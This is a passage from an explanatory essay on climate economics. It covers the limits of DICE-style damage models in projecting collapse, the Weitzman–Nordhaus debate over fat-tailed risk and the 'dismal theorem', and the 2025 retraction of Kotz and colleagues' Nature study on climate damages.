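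Economic growth makes collapse even harder for such a model to produce. DICE and similar models assume that growth comes from technology and population, and then subtract the damage. If income grows by 2% a year, it is 4.4 times today's level after 75 years. Damage would have to exceed 77% of output before people were poorer than they are now. In the DICE equation, that takes about 18 °C of warming:

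√(0.77 / 0.00236) ≈ 18

A model like this can't project collapse, whatever the true risk, because it doesn't include sudden failures or damage that spreads from one part of the economy to the rest. Its low estimates may be reasonable for gradual losses at 2 or 3 °C, but it is circular to use them as evidence against collapse.

Trust and colleagues cite estimates from the same field that put economic losses at 3 °C anywhere from 2% to 44%. Even the highest is far below the 77% loss it would take to leave people poorer than today, so the disagreement has little bearing on whether civilisation could collapse.

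### Weitzman's fat tails and Nordhaus's reply

Weitzman's main criticism, made in a 2009 paper, was that the small chance of a disaster could outweigh everything else in an economic analysis. This depends on whether the probabilities have a "fat tail", meaning they shrink slowly as outcomes get worse.

Many economic models assume that losing money hurts more the poorer you are. In one common version, cutting a person's consumption to a tenth makes them about ten times worse off, and to a hundredth, a hundred times worse off. The table uses invented probabilities to show the effect of this assumption. Each "expected harm" is the harm multiplied by its probability.

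| Consumption left | Harm | Chance (fat tail) | Expected harm | Chance (thin tail) | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one tenth | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 |
| one hundredth | 100 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| one thousandth | 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.4 | 0.0001% | 0.001 |

The worst outcomes add almost nothing to the total if the tail is thin, but if it is fat, each row adds more than the one before and the total grows without limit. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it means society should pay almost anything to reduce the chance of catastrophe. He thought the probabilities for climate sensitivity had a fat tail, because scientists have too little experience of extreme warming to rule it out.

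Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The harm has to become infinite as consumption approaches zero, but people accept small risks of death every day, such as by driving, so they evidently don't treat even death as infinitely bad. The same reasoning would also require unlimited spending on asteroids and every other conceivable disaster. Nordhaus then tested extreme cases in DICE and found that economic catastrophe required a combination of very high climate sensitivity, damage that rises very steeply with warming, and a failure to change policy. Governments would have decades to notice that warming was worse than expected and cut emissions faster.

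Nordhaus was right about the theorem. Weitzman accepted that the harm must have some limit, but added that the answer then depends heavily on where an economist sets it. The tests in DICE are less convincing because they assume that governments would react sensibly as conditions got worse, and the argument for collapse is that they might not.

The tail has also become thinner since they argued. Weitzman's 2009 paper used a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7 °C, while the IPCC now gives about a 5% chance that it exceeds 5 °C. Halstead reports that the chance of 6 °C of warming on current policy once seemed to be more than 10% and is now well below 1%. With Weitzman's own damage function, which puts the loss at 6 °C at 50%, the expected loss from that outcome falls from 5% of world output to less than 0.5%:

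0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

0.01 × 0.50 = 0.5%

That still makes the tail risk worth paying to avoid, since half a per cent of world output is more than $500 billion a year at today's prices. But it no longer clearly dominates the calculation, as Weitzman had feared it would.

### The retraction of Kotz and colleagues' study

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a much higher estimate of damage in *Nature*. By comparing economic growth with weather in more than 1,600 regions, they found that climate change would make average income in 2050 about 19% lower than it would otherwise be, a loss of $38 trillion a year. Past emissions had already made most of that loss unavoidable, so the figure barely depended on which scenario the world followed.

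Retraction Watch counted 168 citations of the study. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks, built the results into the scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate risk. Trust and colleagues also relied on the study's 19% figure in their report.

In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques. Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that the results depended heavily on faulty data from Uzbekistan, which contained implausible swings in output. A few extreme values can skew a global estimate if they coincide with unusual weather. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. The other critique showed that Kotz and colleagues had treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they are, which made the results look too certain.

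Kotz and colleagues corrected the data and changed parts of their method. According to Associated Press' *Researchers slightly lower study's estimate of drop in global income* (2025), the estimated loss of income by 2050 fell only from 19% to 17%. The chance that damage by mid-century would cost more than building resilience fell from 99% to 91%. The likely range for the income loss changed more, widening from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper in December 2025. Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says they will submit a new version for peer review.

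Kotz told the Associated Press that the heart of the study was unchanged. Pielke, in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, calls the paper fatally flawed and complains that *Nature* took more than 18 months to retract it. The small change in the central figure is less reassuring than Kotz suggests, because it depends on changes to the method as well as the corrected data. But as EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* points out, one flawed paper doesn't discredit the whole field.

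The retraction also has little bearing on the risk of collapse. Trust and colleagues note that the method couldn't produce a recession, however severe the climate shocks, and that it excluded conflict, migration and tipping points.
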